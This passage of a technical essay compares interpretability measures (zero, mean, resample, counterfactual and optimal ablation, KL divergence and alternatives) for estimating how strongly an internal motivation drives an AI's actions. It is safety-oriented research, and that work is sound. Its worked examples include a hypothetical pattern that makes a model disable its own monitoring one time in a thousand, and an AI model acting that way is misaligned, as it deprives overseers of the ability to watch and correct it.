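be the average loss when a replaces the component's output on every input, and let a\* be the value that makes g smallest. Now take any random replacement R that is independent of X. Knowing that R happened to equal a says nothing about which input came up, so the average loss in those cases is exactly g(a). The overall loss is then the average of g(a) over the possible values of R, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

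$$\mathbb{E}[g(R)] \ge g(a^*)$$

Zero, mean and resample ablation all satisfy the independence condition, so none of them can do better than a\*. Li and Janson attribute any excess over the figure for a\* entirely to spoofing.

The proof works for any loss, including KL with its arguments in the order Mallen's formula uses. But it concerns averages over the reference set, while the formula gives the influence in a single context. In the robot's empty room, for example, zero ablation has no effect and optimal ablation has an effect of 0.28 nats. The proof also doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because the replacement there depends on x and can preserve useful information about x. Li and Janson acknowledge that the minimum may still contain some spoofing. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, there may be no value that hedges between the possible inputs.

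### How large the differences are in language models

Li and Janson tested the methods on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task, which uses Mary-and-John sentences like those of Makelov and colleagues. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks separately. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names with other random names. They found the optimal constants by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Their loss was KL(p || q) averaged over prompts, where p is the default model's distribution and q is the ablated model's. Mallen uses the reverse order, so the percentages below may not carry over to influence as Mallen defines it. The default model's loss against itself is zero, so the average loss after ablation equals the "gap" that the ablation causes.

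| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing it with a better constant would have avoided about 89% of the damage done by zero ablation and 67% of the damage done by mean ablation. If all of this avoidable damage comes from spoofing, then most of what researchers had measured with these methods was the effect of false information. The choice of replacement also changes which components look important, since zero ablation ranks them quite differently from counterfactual ablation.

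The high correlation between optimal and counterfactual ablation supports optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard. Li and Janson regard it as the best of the earlier methods because it leaves most of the sentence unchanged, which limits contradictions between components. But the two methods agree mainly on how they rank components. They give similar gaps for the median component, but the average gap is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation, so the methods must differ greatly on a minority of components.

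Li and Janson also tested circuits, small sets of connections that are supposed to account for a task, by ablating everything outside them. When they kept 1,000 of GPT-2's roughly 32,000 connections, optimal ablation of the rest gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resample ablation. They also compared automatically discovered circuits with one that earlier researchers had traced by hand. Smaller automatic circuits beat the hand-traced one by 84–85% under the other methods, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size beat it by only 29%. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made a good circuit look bad, which is plausible if the hand-traced circuit contains the important parts.

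Later tests are less favourable to optimal ablation, but they measure something different. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, used the various replacement values to search for circuits. On a scale where 0 is best, the circuits they found in GPT-2 scored 0.30 with optimal constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with counterfactuals. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, which is about four times larger, the scores on the same task were 0.16, 0.18 and 0.15, and on multiple-choice questions 0.11, 0.21 and 0.07. Mueller and colleagues expected the counterfactual circuits to score best, because they scored every circuit by counterfactual ablation. They also fitted the constants before the search, whereas Li and Janson fit them during it. Mueller and colleagues didn't try optimal ablation on their larger models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, because it takes too long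 to run. So the benchmark doesn't show whether the 11% and 33% figures hold beyond GPT-2.

In more recent models, zero and mean ablation often give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the score by 40.6 points. Replacing their outputs with means lowered it by 36.3 points, a difference within the variation between samples. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the drops in grammatical accuracy under the two methods. The drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the first five models, the average activations are almost exactly zero, so both methods insert nearly the same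 values. In GPT-2, the averages are often far from zero. Some of the disagreement that Li and Janson found between zero and mean ablation may therefore be specific to GPT-2.

The same reasoning applies to weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced damaged weights with zero or with an average. Using the matrix-wide average instead of zero typically changed the KL divergence by about 2%, because that average is tiny, but using column averages changed it by about 55%. Close agreement between two replacements shows that the result doesn't depend on which one is used, though it doesn't rule out spoofing, since two nearly equal values would have the same problem.

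### Activations outside the normal range

A replacement can push a network into internal states that ordinary inputs never produce, which researchers often call "out of distribution". This can happen even when every inserted value comes from a real activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a disc. Suppose two activations always stay within a disc of radius r around some centre. One natural state lies at (r, 0) from the centre and another at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r). Each coordinate occurs naturally, but the combined point is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The same problem arises for some pair of natural states in any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

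If the unnatural part of the change lies in a direction that the later layers ignore, it doesn't affect the output. But it may also activate a unit that outputs 0 on every natural input. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with a hidden unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄). The unit outputs 0 for both kinds of class A input, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and for both kinds of class B input, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the class A average minus the class B average to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network changes its answer to A entirely because of this unit, which plays no part in recognising natural class A inputs.

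A researcher can also miss such a change by testing too few contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can push the answer to a third class, C. After the same intervention, the answer is still A when the signal is below 0.75, but it becomes C between 0.75 and 1, although no natural input would produce C at that signal level.

Li and Janson think "out of distribution" is the wrong criterion. Each activation in a layer can nearly always be predicted from the others, so changing one almost always creates a combination that has never occurred, and many of these combinations are harmless. A natural value can also spoof, as when the robot's pattern takes the value for an empty room while trash is in view.

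Liu and Chen's experiments in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) support the view that distance from normal activations is a poor warning sign. They added artificial pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' decisions stayed the same, but unnatural internal states could activate them. Liu and Chen then patched activations to change the model's answer, such as from "he" to "she", and checked which successes disappeared when they switched the pathways off. They scored each warning sign by how often it ranked a pathway-dependent success above a genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the pronoun task, two standard measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task.

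In a better test, Liu and Chen forced neurons later in the network back into the range they occupy in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the added pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen deliberately kept the search away from the direction the model normally uses. So this kind of error may be rare in ordinary experiments, at least in the form the test can detect.

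Liu and Chen's results are more worrying for methods that optimise. When they trained a patching direction to produce the desired answer in a model with added pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mostly on those pathways. Optimal ablation also searches for a value that produces a desired output, in this case the default one. Li and Janson concede that this may activate unused mechanisms, though they doubt that a network would have many spare ones for a complex task. If it does activate them, the ablated model imitates the default in an abnormal way, and the component's influence is underestimated. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen reduced the share of pathway-dependent successes to under 5% by penalising unnatural activity in later layers during the search. A similar penalty might help when fitting an ablation constant.

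Adding random noise is a poor choice. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted prompts by either adding strong noise to key words or swapping them for similar words, then restored parts of the original run. The middle layers of GPT-2 XL appeared two to five times as important for recalling facts with noise as with swapped words. On the indirect-object task, noise also made one early attention head look harmful, although that head normally helps by flagging a repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's mechanism, and they recommend swapping words.

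However, swapping requires a suitable second input to pair with each original. Li and Janson note that "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city" have different lengths, so every word after "not" lines up with the wrong activation. Finding that second input is harder when the removed part is a motive. Removing trash from a picture is easy enough, but nobody knows how to edit a prompt so that only the model's desire for reward disappears.

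Another solution would be to train the network to cope with missing parts. Dropout, a training method that randomly zeroes activations, trains later layers to treat zero as "no information". But dropout changes the model under study and tends to spread each computation over several components, which makes single ablations less informative.

### Whether the minimum is the right baseline

Li and Janson chose the minimum to measure how well the model could have performed without this component's information. Their argument is convincing for that purpose, because if a constant does as well as the component, the component's responses to the input weren't needed. But Mallen's definition concerns responsibility for the AI's actions, and a pattern can be responsible for those actions without carrying any information.

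Suppose further training makes the robot's pattern switch on in more and more situations, until the robot tries to grab whatever the camera shows. The logits depend on s exactly as before. The table gives the average influence over all images.

| Share of images with the pattern on | Zero ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 1.05 | 0 |

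Zero ablation and optimal ablation agree when the pattern is rare. As the pattern becomes more common, the effect measured by zero ablation grows, while the effect measured by optimal ablation falls back to 0 because the best constant replacement is now the pattern's own output. When the pattern is always on, mean, resample and counterfactual ablation also give 0, even though the pattern is the robot's strongest habit. A motivation that shapes everything an AI does would be a pattern of this kind, and it would be the one a safety researcher most wanted to find.

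The same thing happens in ordinary language tasks. In the indirect-object sentences, the next word should always be a name. A component that pushes the model towards names in general has the same effect on every prompt, so mean ablation over those prompts preserves that effect. Zeroing the component would show that the model depends on it.

Zero is not a reliable alternative, though. It works for the robot because s = 0 happens to mean "off". A second robot could have a pattern that outputs 5 when off and 6 when on, and a next layer that subtracts 5. It would behave identically to the first on every image, but zeroing its pattern would be equivalent to setting s to −5 in the first robot, and the influence in front of trash would rise from 1.05 to about 3.2 nats. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation in its main experiments because mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads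 in a pilot on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The paper interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* takes the opposite approach and searches for the most damaging ablation. This suits a claim that something doesn't matter, because such a claim should hold even in the worst case. To show that some information does matter, it makes sense to use the least damaging constant, since the remaining damage can't then be blamed on a bad choice of constant.

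To claim that a pattern is responsible for an action, a researcher needs the value the component would have if the pattern were off, rather than either extreme. For the trash-grabber, the researcher can read that value from images without trash, and using it gives 1.05 nats for both robots. If a motivation is always on, no context provides this value, so the researcher would have to get it elsewhere, such as from a version of the model from before the motivation developed. They would then need to show that the later layers still respond to that value as "off".

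## What the KL divergence counts and what it ignores

Once a researcher has chosen an operation and a replacement value, each context yields two distributions, the default p and the intervened q. The KL divergence reduces them to a single number that measures how far the probabilities moved, but not which action the pattern favoured, whether it helped, or how much the actions matter. It also weights the same push on an action very differently depending on how likely that action already was.

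### The order of the two distributions

For the cleaning robot with trash in view, p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and q = (0.30, 0.50, 0.20), and KL(q || p) is 1.05 nats. Swapping the distributions gives a smaller number:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = 0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.30} + 0.08\ln\frac{0.08}{0.50} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.20} = 0.989 - 0.147 - 0.046 \approx 0.80$$

KL(q || p) weights each log ratio by how often the ablated robot takes the action, and KL(p || q) weights it by how often the intact robot does. The two values differ modestly here, but they can differ greatly when an action is rare under one of the distributions.

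Suppose a pattern stops the robot from picking up people's phones. With the pattern in place, the robot grabs a phone one time in a million. Without it, the robot grabs the phone one time in ten, and the other actions keep their relative probabilities. KL(q || p) is then 1.06 nats and KL(p || q) is 0.11. If instead the pattern is the robot's main reason for grabbing phones, and removing it lowers the probability from one in ten to one in a million, KL(q || p) is 0.11 and KL(p || q) is 1.06. KL(q || p) grows when removing a pattern makes the model take actions that it almost never takes by default, and KL(p || q) grows when the removal suppresses actions that it usually or sometimes takes.

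KL(q || p) is infinite if the ablated model might take an action to which the default model gives probability zero, and KL(p || q) is infinite if the ablation rules out an action that the default model might take. A softmax over finite logits never produces an exact zero, but rounding or a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens can.

Mallen's formula, KL(q || p), puts the ablated distribution first, whereas most interpretability studies, including Timkey and van Schijndel's, start with the default distribution. Timkey and van Schijndel chose a divergence over accuracy because they wanted to measure how much the predictions changed, not whether they got worse. KL(p || q) is attractive partly because it equals the extra prediction error from using the ablated model to predict the intact model's outputs, which is close to what language models are trained to minimise. Mallen gives no reason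 for using the opposite order, so little can be inferred from it.

The order of the two distributions still matters for safety. If a removal eliminates an action with default probability p_a and leaves the others in proportion, every remaining probability is divided by 1 − p_a, and KL(q || p) is −ln(1 − p_a). A pattern solely responsible for something the model does half the time has an influence of 0.69 nats. A pattern solely responsible for the model disabling its own monitoring one time in a thousand has an influence of only 0.001 nats. In that second case, KL(p || q) would be infinite if the removal brought the probability to exactly zero, but only about 0.013 nats if it brought it to one in a billion. Mallen's order is good at detecting inhibitions but poor at detecting patterns that occasionally produce a rare action. Reporting both orders would take almost no extra computation, since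 they use the same probabilities.

### From a vote to a divergence

Suppose a pattern's only effect is a vote of b for action a, so that it adds b to that action's logit, and let q_a be the action's probability without the pattern. Adding b multiplies that action's exponential by e^b, so the softmax has to divide all the probabilities by

$$Z = 1 - q_a + q_a e^{b}$$

to make them sum to one again. With the pattern present, p_a = q_a e^b / Z, and every other action c has p_c = q_c / Z. The log ratio ln(q/p) is therefore ln Z − b for action a and ln Z for every other action. Averaging over q gives

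$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \ln\left(1 - q_a + q_a e^{b}\right) - b\,q_a$$

The table applies this to a vote of b = 1.

| Probability without the vote | Probability with the vote | Influence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.0070 |
| 0.10 | 0.232 | 0.0586 |
| 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.1201 |
| 0.90 | 0.961 | 0.0347 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.0037 |

The same vote counts about 33 times less at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.50. This effect, called saturation, occurs because further support for an action that is already nearly certain can barely change the distribution.

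Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem with probabilities. Adding 2 to the answer's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. They consider logits a more natural unit for a language model because the model's components add their outputs together. A component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the model does.

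Whether saturation is a flaw depends on what "influence" means. Mallen defines it through action probabilities, and by that definition the low figure is correct, because a model that would take the action 99% of the time without the pattern hardly depends on it. But two models with equally strong trash-grabbing patterns could get very different figures because their other patterns vote differently. Someone who wants to know how strongly a motive pushes toward an action should look at its vote directly.

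When a pattern votes on several actions, adding b_c to the logit of each action c, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \ln\sum_c q_c e^{b_c} - \sum_c q_c b_c$$

For the trash-grabber, whose votes are 3.40 for grabbing, 0.47 for moving on and 0 for waiting, this is ln 10 − 1.255, which is again 1.05 nats.

For small votes on a single action, expanding the logarithm gives a simpler rule:

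$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,b^2\,q_a(1 - q_a)$$

KL(p || q) has the same approximation, so the order of p and q makes little difference when the effect is small. The approximation is already rough at b = 1. At a probability of 0.50 it gives 0.125, close to the true 0.120, but at 0.99 it gives 0.0050 instead of the true 0.0037.

Influence grows roughly with the square of a small vote, so doubling the vote roughly quadruples its influence, and influences do not simply add. When a weak pattern votes on several actions, its influence is approximately half the variance of its votes under q. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, so the joint influence of two weak patterns equals the sum of their separate influences only if their votes are uncorrelated. The joint influence is larger than that sum if the patterns favour the same actions and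 smaller if they favour different ones, and opposite votes can cancel entirely.

Removing motivations one at a time can understate the influence of a kludge, which consists of many small motivations. Suppose a hundred motivations each add 0.02 to the logit of the same action, together raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.88. Removing one of them gives an influence of about 0.00002 nats, and the hundred separate influences add up to about 0.002. Removing all of them at once gives 0.43 nats, roughly 200 times as much. A researcher who tested the motivations one by one could conclude that none of them mattered. Because separate influences need not add up to the joint influence, a statement like "this pattern accounts for 30% of the total influence" has no clear meaning.

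### A number without a sign

The KL divergence is never negative, so it can't distinguish a pattern that supports an action from one that opposes it. If an action has probability 0.50 without a pattern, a vote of +1 and a vote of −1 both have an influence of 0.12 nats, although removing the vote lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.50 in the first case and raises it from 0.27 to 0.50 in the second. The KL divergence alone therefore can't show whether a supposed motivation favours the actions it should. The log ratios for the individual actions, which are already calculated in computing the divergence, can show this.

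For some purposes the missing sign is an advantage. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for the circuit behind a behaviour. It works backwards from the model's output, tries removing each connection between components, and deletes it permanently if the average KL(p || q) rises by less than a chosen threshold. The researchers also tried steering the search by logit difference, which for the indirect-object task is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. The known circuit for that task has a logit difference of 3.55, but candidate circuits in a single run of an early version ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. A candidate can overshoot because some attention heads reduce the logit difference, and deleting them makes the model look better at the task than it is. In a version of the search that tried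 to match the model's own score, an overshoot led ACDC to discard components it would otherwise have kept.

The KL divergence counts overshooting as a deviation like any other. The researchers called it the least flawed measure they tried, although it did poorly on one of their tasks, completing the documentation of a Python function. It also did not fully solve the problem of heads that oppose the right answer, and ACDC found those heads only at very small thresholds. Heimersheim and Nanda add that penalising every deviation also picks up a lot of variation the researcher may not care about.

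A signed measure can also hide opposing components if negative values are set to zero. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2 with a smaller model trained to imitate it. They defined a component's influence as the drop in logit difference when they ablated it, divided by the largest drop for any component, with negative values set to zero. One of GPT-2's feed-forward blocks pushed the model towards repeating the last number in a sequence instead of giving the next one, and ablating it raised the logit difference by 0.146. On their scale, such a component has zero influence. That makes sense for their purpose, which was to measure contributions to a task, but it would be wrong for Mallen's, because a pattern that makes an AI worse at its task still affects what the AI does.

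### Comparing KL with prediction loss

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed comparison of the KL divergence with a measure of usefulness. It studies one attention head in GPT-2 Small that mostly prevents naive repetition. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

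To test how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does and measured KL(p || q) on ordinary web text. They divided the result by the divergence from replacing the head's whole direct contribution to the output with its average. The ratio was 23.1%, so they attributed the other 76.9% of the head's effect to copy suppression.

They repeated the calculation with prediction loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The result was 82% when they averaged the change in loss, so that decreases offset increases, and 45% when they averaged the size of the change regardless of direction.

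A small example shows how the figures can differ so much. Suppose removing the whole head changes the loss by +0.30 on one word and −0.20 on another. The average change is 0.05, and its average size, ignoring sign, is 0.25. Suppose the partial removal changes the loss by +0.15 and −0.13 on the same words. The average change is then 0.01, so copy suppression seems to account for 80% of the head's net benefit. But the average size is 0.14, so by that measure copy suppression accounts for only 44%. The net figure measures how much of the head's usefulness the explanation preserves. To score well on the absolute figure, the explanation must also reproduce the head's effects on each word, good and bad.

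The difference is large because the head's effects nearly cancel. McDougall and colleagues found that the head made the prediction worse on almost as many words as it improved. Most heads in GPT-2 Small's last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of words, and two are harmful on most words even though they help on average. A pattern's average usefulness can therefore be close to zero even when it constantly changes what the model does.

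The KL divergence gives a higher figure than 45%, even though it also ignores direction. This is probably partly because of the square in the small-vote rule. If the partial removal shrank every disturbance to 55% of its original size, the divergence would fall to about 0.55², or 30%, of its original value, and the recovered share would be 70%. The KL divergence also depends mostly on the words where removing the head has a large effect, and copy suppression explains those best. Copy suppression accounted for 88.1% of the effect among the 1% of words where removing the head caused the most divergence, and for 73.3% of the absolute change in loss among those where the loss changed most.

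McDougall and colleagues also point out that a change to an unlikely word's probability can affect the loss without much affecting the divergence. If the probability of the word that actually comes next drops from 0.001 to 0.0005, the loss rises by 0.69, while the KL divergence is about 0.0002 nats in either order. They saw this effect when they ablated only the head's indirect effects through later layers. Also ablating the route through a second copy-suppressing head roughly doubled the rise in loss but hardly changed the divergence.

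The 76.9% figure should also be compared with the scores of other heads. McDougall and colleagues report that similar ablations recovered more than half of the KL divergence for many other heads, so a score above 50% is not by itself strong evidence of copy suppression. This head still scored higher than any other they tested.

### Alternative measures

The table gives six measures for the trash-grabbing pattern when trash is in view. The last row assumes a reward of 1 for grabbing and 0 for anything else.

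| Measure | Result | Possible range | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, intervened distribution first | 1.05 | 0 to infinity | No |
| KL, default distribution first | 0.80 | 0 to infinity | No |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.21 | 0 to 0.69 | No |
| Total variation | 0.60 | 0 to 1 | No |
| Change in logit difference, grab against move on | 2.93 | Unlimited | Yes |
| Change in expected reward | 0.60 | −1 to 1 | Yes |

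The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2, and takes the mean of KL(p || m) and KL(q || m). *IHDec* gives three reasons for preferring it when measuring the influence of part of a prompt. First, it is symmetric, and an ablation supposedly has no natural direction. Second, it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, so scores are comparable and never infinite. Third, a small value implies that the two distributions are hard to tell apart.

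The symmetry argument is weak for Mallen's purpose, because the default model is the one whose behaviour needs explaining, which makes it a natural reference. Boundedness is useful, but it can make the Jensen–Shannon divergence nearly the same for a mediocre safeguard and an excellent one. Suppose removing an inhibition raises the probability of a harmful action to 0.1. If the inhibition had been keeping that probability at one in a thousand, KL(q || p) is 0.37 nats. If it had been keeping it at one in a billion, KL(q || p) is 1.75 nats. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.033 nats in the first case and 0.036 in the second.

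As its third reason, *IHDec* states that the divergence is a lower bound on the error rate of the best possible classifier for telling the distributions apart. This can't be literally right, because when the distributions have no actions in common, the divergence is at its maximum but the best classifier makes no errors. *IHDec* is right that a small divergence means the distributions are nearly indistinguishable, but the same is true of a small KL divergence, so this is no reason to prefer one over the other. *IHDec* sensibly treats the divergence as a proxy for influence, not as proof of a direct causal effect, since deleting part of a prompt also changes the prompt's length and the position of everything after the deleted part.

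Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which equals the total probability that moves from some actions to others. In the robot's case, 0.60 moves from grabbing to the other two actions. This is probably the easiest measure to explain to a non-specialist. It also gives the error rate that *IHDec* sought. If the intact and ablated robots are equally likely beforehand, someone who sees a single action and guesses which robot took it will be wrong at least (1 − 0.60)/2 = 20% of the time.

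Pinsker's inequality connects total variation to the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

For the robot, the right-hand side is 0.72, or 0.63 with KL(p || q), and the true total variation of 0.60 is below both. An influence of 0.02 nats guarantees that at most 10 percentage points of probability have moved. But a small total variation does not guarantee a small influence. If a removal raises an action's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, total variation is 0.01, but KL(q || p) is 0.22 nats.

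Logit differences keep the sign of an effect and avoid saturation. A logit difference is the logarithm of how many times more probable one action is than another. Removing the trash-grabbing pattern lowers the logit difference for grabbing over moving on from 2.42 to −0.51, a drop of 2.93. The result depends on which actions the researcher compares, and the drop for grabbing over waiting is 3.40. Comparing "Mary" with "John" ignores any component that favours names in general, which can be useful, but a comparison of two actions may also miss a pattern that shifts probability to a third.

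In multiple-choice tasks, the scale used to measure a component's effect can hide part of it. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures how much the correct answer's logit changes relative to the average logit of all four options, because a component may support the correct answer only by lowering the wrong ones. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that when a component pushes an answer down, the effect is visible in logits but can disappear in probabilities, where an unlikely answer and a strongly opposed one are both close to zero. It also reports probabilities, because they can be compared across models with different logit scales and show whether a change is specific to the answers or affects the whole vocabulary.

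Logit differences can also mislead. If a model strongly prefers the wrong answer, any damage that makes its output more random will raise the logit difference in favour of the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and checking the individual logits. They trust logit difference most when the measures disagree, but consider the KL divergence a good choice for comparing the whole output. Mallen's definition concerns all of an AI's actions, so the KL divergence is better suited as the main figure. Logit differences can then show which actions the pattern promoted.

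The change in expected reward is the closest of these measures to the rest of Mallen's argument, in which training selects patterns for the consequences of their actions. For a single decision, it is the sum over actions of (p − q) times the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is at most the total variation and can be much smaller. If the robot earns 0.7 for grabbing, 1 for moving on and nothing for waiting, the expected reward is 0.90 × 0.7 + 0.08 = 0.71 for the intact robot and 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.50 = 0.71 for the ablated one. The pattern has an influence of 1.05 nats, but removing it doesn't change the expected reward.

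Reward can also capture what the KL divergence misses, because it reflects how much each action matters. The pattern that disables monitoring one time in a thousand has an influence of only 0.001 nats, the same as if the action were harmless, such as waving. If the developers assign a penalty of 10,000 to disabling the monitoring, removing the pattern reduces the expected penalty by 10 per decision. But someone has to choose the penalties, and the result is only as good as that choice. A researcher can compute the KL divergence without making that judgement, before knowing which actions are dangerous.

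## Which actions and which contexts are counted

The cleaning robot has only three actions, but for a language model, a researcher has to choose what counts as an action. It could be the next token, the whole response, a tool call such as a command to delete a file, or a decision that many different responses can express, such as accepting or refusing a request. The same ablation can produce a large KL divergence under one of these definitions and zero under another. The researcher also has to choose which contexts to measure. If a pattern matters only in rare contexts, the average KL divergence can be close to zero even when the effect in those contexts is large.

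### From tokens to whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. For a response of two tokens, the log ratio between the ablated model q and the default model p splits into two terms:

$$\ln\frac{q(x_1,x_2)}{p(x_1,x_2)} = \ln\frac{q(x_1)}{p(x_1)} + \ln\frac{q(x_2\mid x_1)}{p(x_2\mid x_1)}$$

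Averaging the first term over the ablated model's responses gives the KL divergence for the first token. Averaging the second gives the divergence for the second token, weighted by how often the ablated model writes each first token. Repeating the step for longer responses gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

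The divergence between whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over text sampled from the first distribution. In Mallen's formula, the first distribution is the ablated model's.

Suppose the default model begins its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, while the ablated model begins with each half the time. The first token contributes 0.51 nats. After "Sure" the two models continue identically, but after "Sorry" they differ by another 0.40 nats. The ablated model begins with "Sorry" half the time, so the total is 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.71 nats. A researcher who computed the same per-token divergences on the default model's text would weight the 0.40 nats by 0.1 instead and get 0.55, which is not the KL divergence between the two models' responses.

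The chain rule also covers an agent that takes turns with an environment, such as a search engine or a file system. Write h for everything that has happened so far, a for an action and o for what the environment returns. The probability of an episode is then

$$q(\text{episode}) = \prod_t q(a_t\mid h_t)\; e(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

where e is the environment's own probability of returning o. The default agent's episode has the same e factors, so they cancel in the ratio q/p and only the action probabilities remain. A search engine that returns random results adds nothing to the influence directly, though it does affect which situations the agent ends up in. The cancellation fails if the environment responds to something other than the actions. For example, the ablated model might run more slowly and cause a tool to time out.

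Summing over tokens can rank a pattern with many trivial effects above one with a single important effect. Suppose removing one pattern changes each of 500 tokens by 0.01 nats, while removing another changes a single token by 1 nat. The response-level influences are 5 nats and 1 nat. But 0.01 nats is roughly what it takes to shift the choice between "but" and "however" from 57–43 to 50–50, whereas 1 nat is enough to raise the probability of deleting a file from 3.5% to 50%. The 5 nats reflect a real difference, because someone who knew both models' probabilities could tell which model had written the text about 94% of the time, but they might not care about that difference.

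### Wording and decisions

Even a single token can mix wording with substance. Suppose the default model answers a request with "Sure", "Yes" or "No" with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the ablated model does so with probabilities 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01. At the level of tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.50} + 0.89\ln\frac{0.89}{0.49} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.01} \approx 0.37$$

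Both models accept 99% of the time, so the decision-level divergence is 0. An ablation that raised the refusal rate from 1% to 18% without changing the ratio of "Sure" to "Yes" would also have a token-level divergence of about 0.37 nats.

Grouping actions can never raise the KL divergence. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, and it follows from the chain rule if one imagines the model choosing a group first and then an action within it:

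$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{actions}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{groups}} + \mathbb{E}_{g\sim q}\left[\mathrm{KL}_{\text{within } g}\right]$$

The last term is never negative, so the divergence between groups is at most the divergence between actions. In the example, the groups contribute 0 and the choice between "Sure" and "Yes" contributes all 0.37 nats. If the divergence between whole responses is tiny, so is the divergence for any decision determined by the response. If the divergence between whole responses is large, the decisions may or may not have changed.

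This seems to favour measuring decisions, but someone has to list them in advance, and a pattern may affect one that nobody listed. It is also hard to tell which differences are only in wording. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, studied how single tokens affect GPT-3.5's final answers. They took one response, tried the probable alternatives at each token, sampled many continuations from each, and grouped the results by final answer. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely until token 34, when the distribution collapsed to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Responses forked at some unsurprising tokens, such as the year in "The current year is", but also at punctuation marks and at a choice between "that" and "who".

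*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares a language model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same issue arises here, although this is not an ablation. On the trained model's text, the two models' next-token distributions were almost the same at more than 98% of positions under one training method and more than 83% under another. The team then had the original model solve competition mathematics problems, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two diverged by more than a threshold. With the first training method, replacing about 38 tokens per response, under 4% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, about the trained model's own level. Replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens per response with the original model's lowered its accuracy to about 8%.

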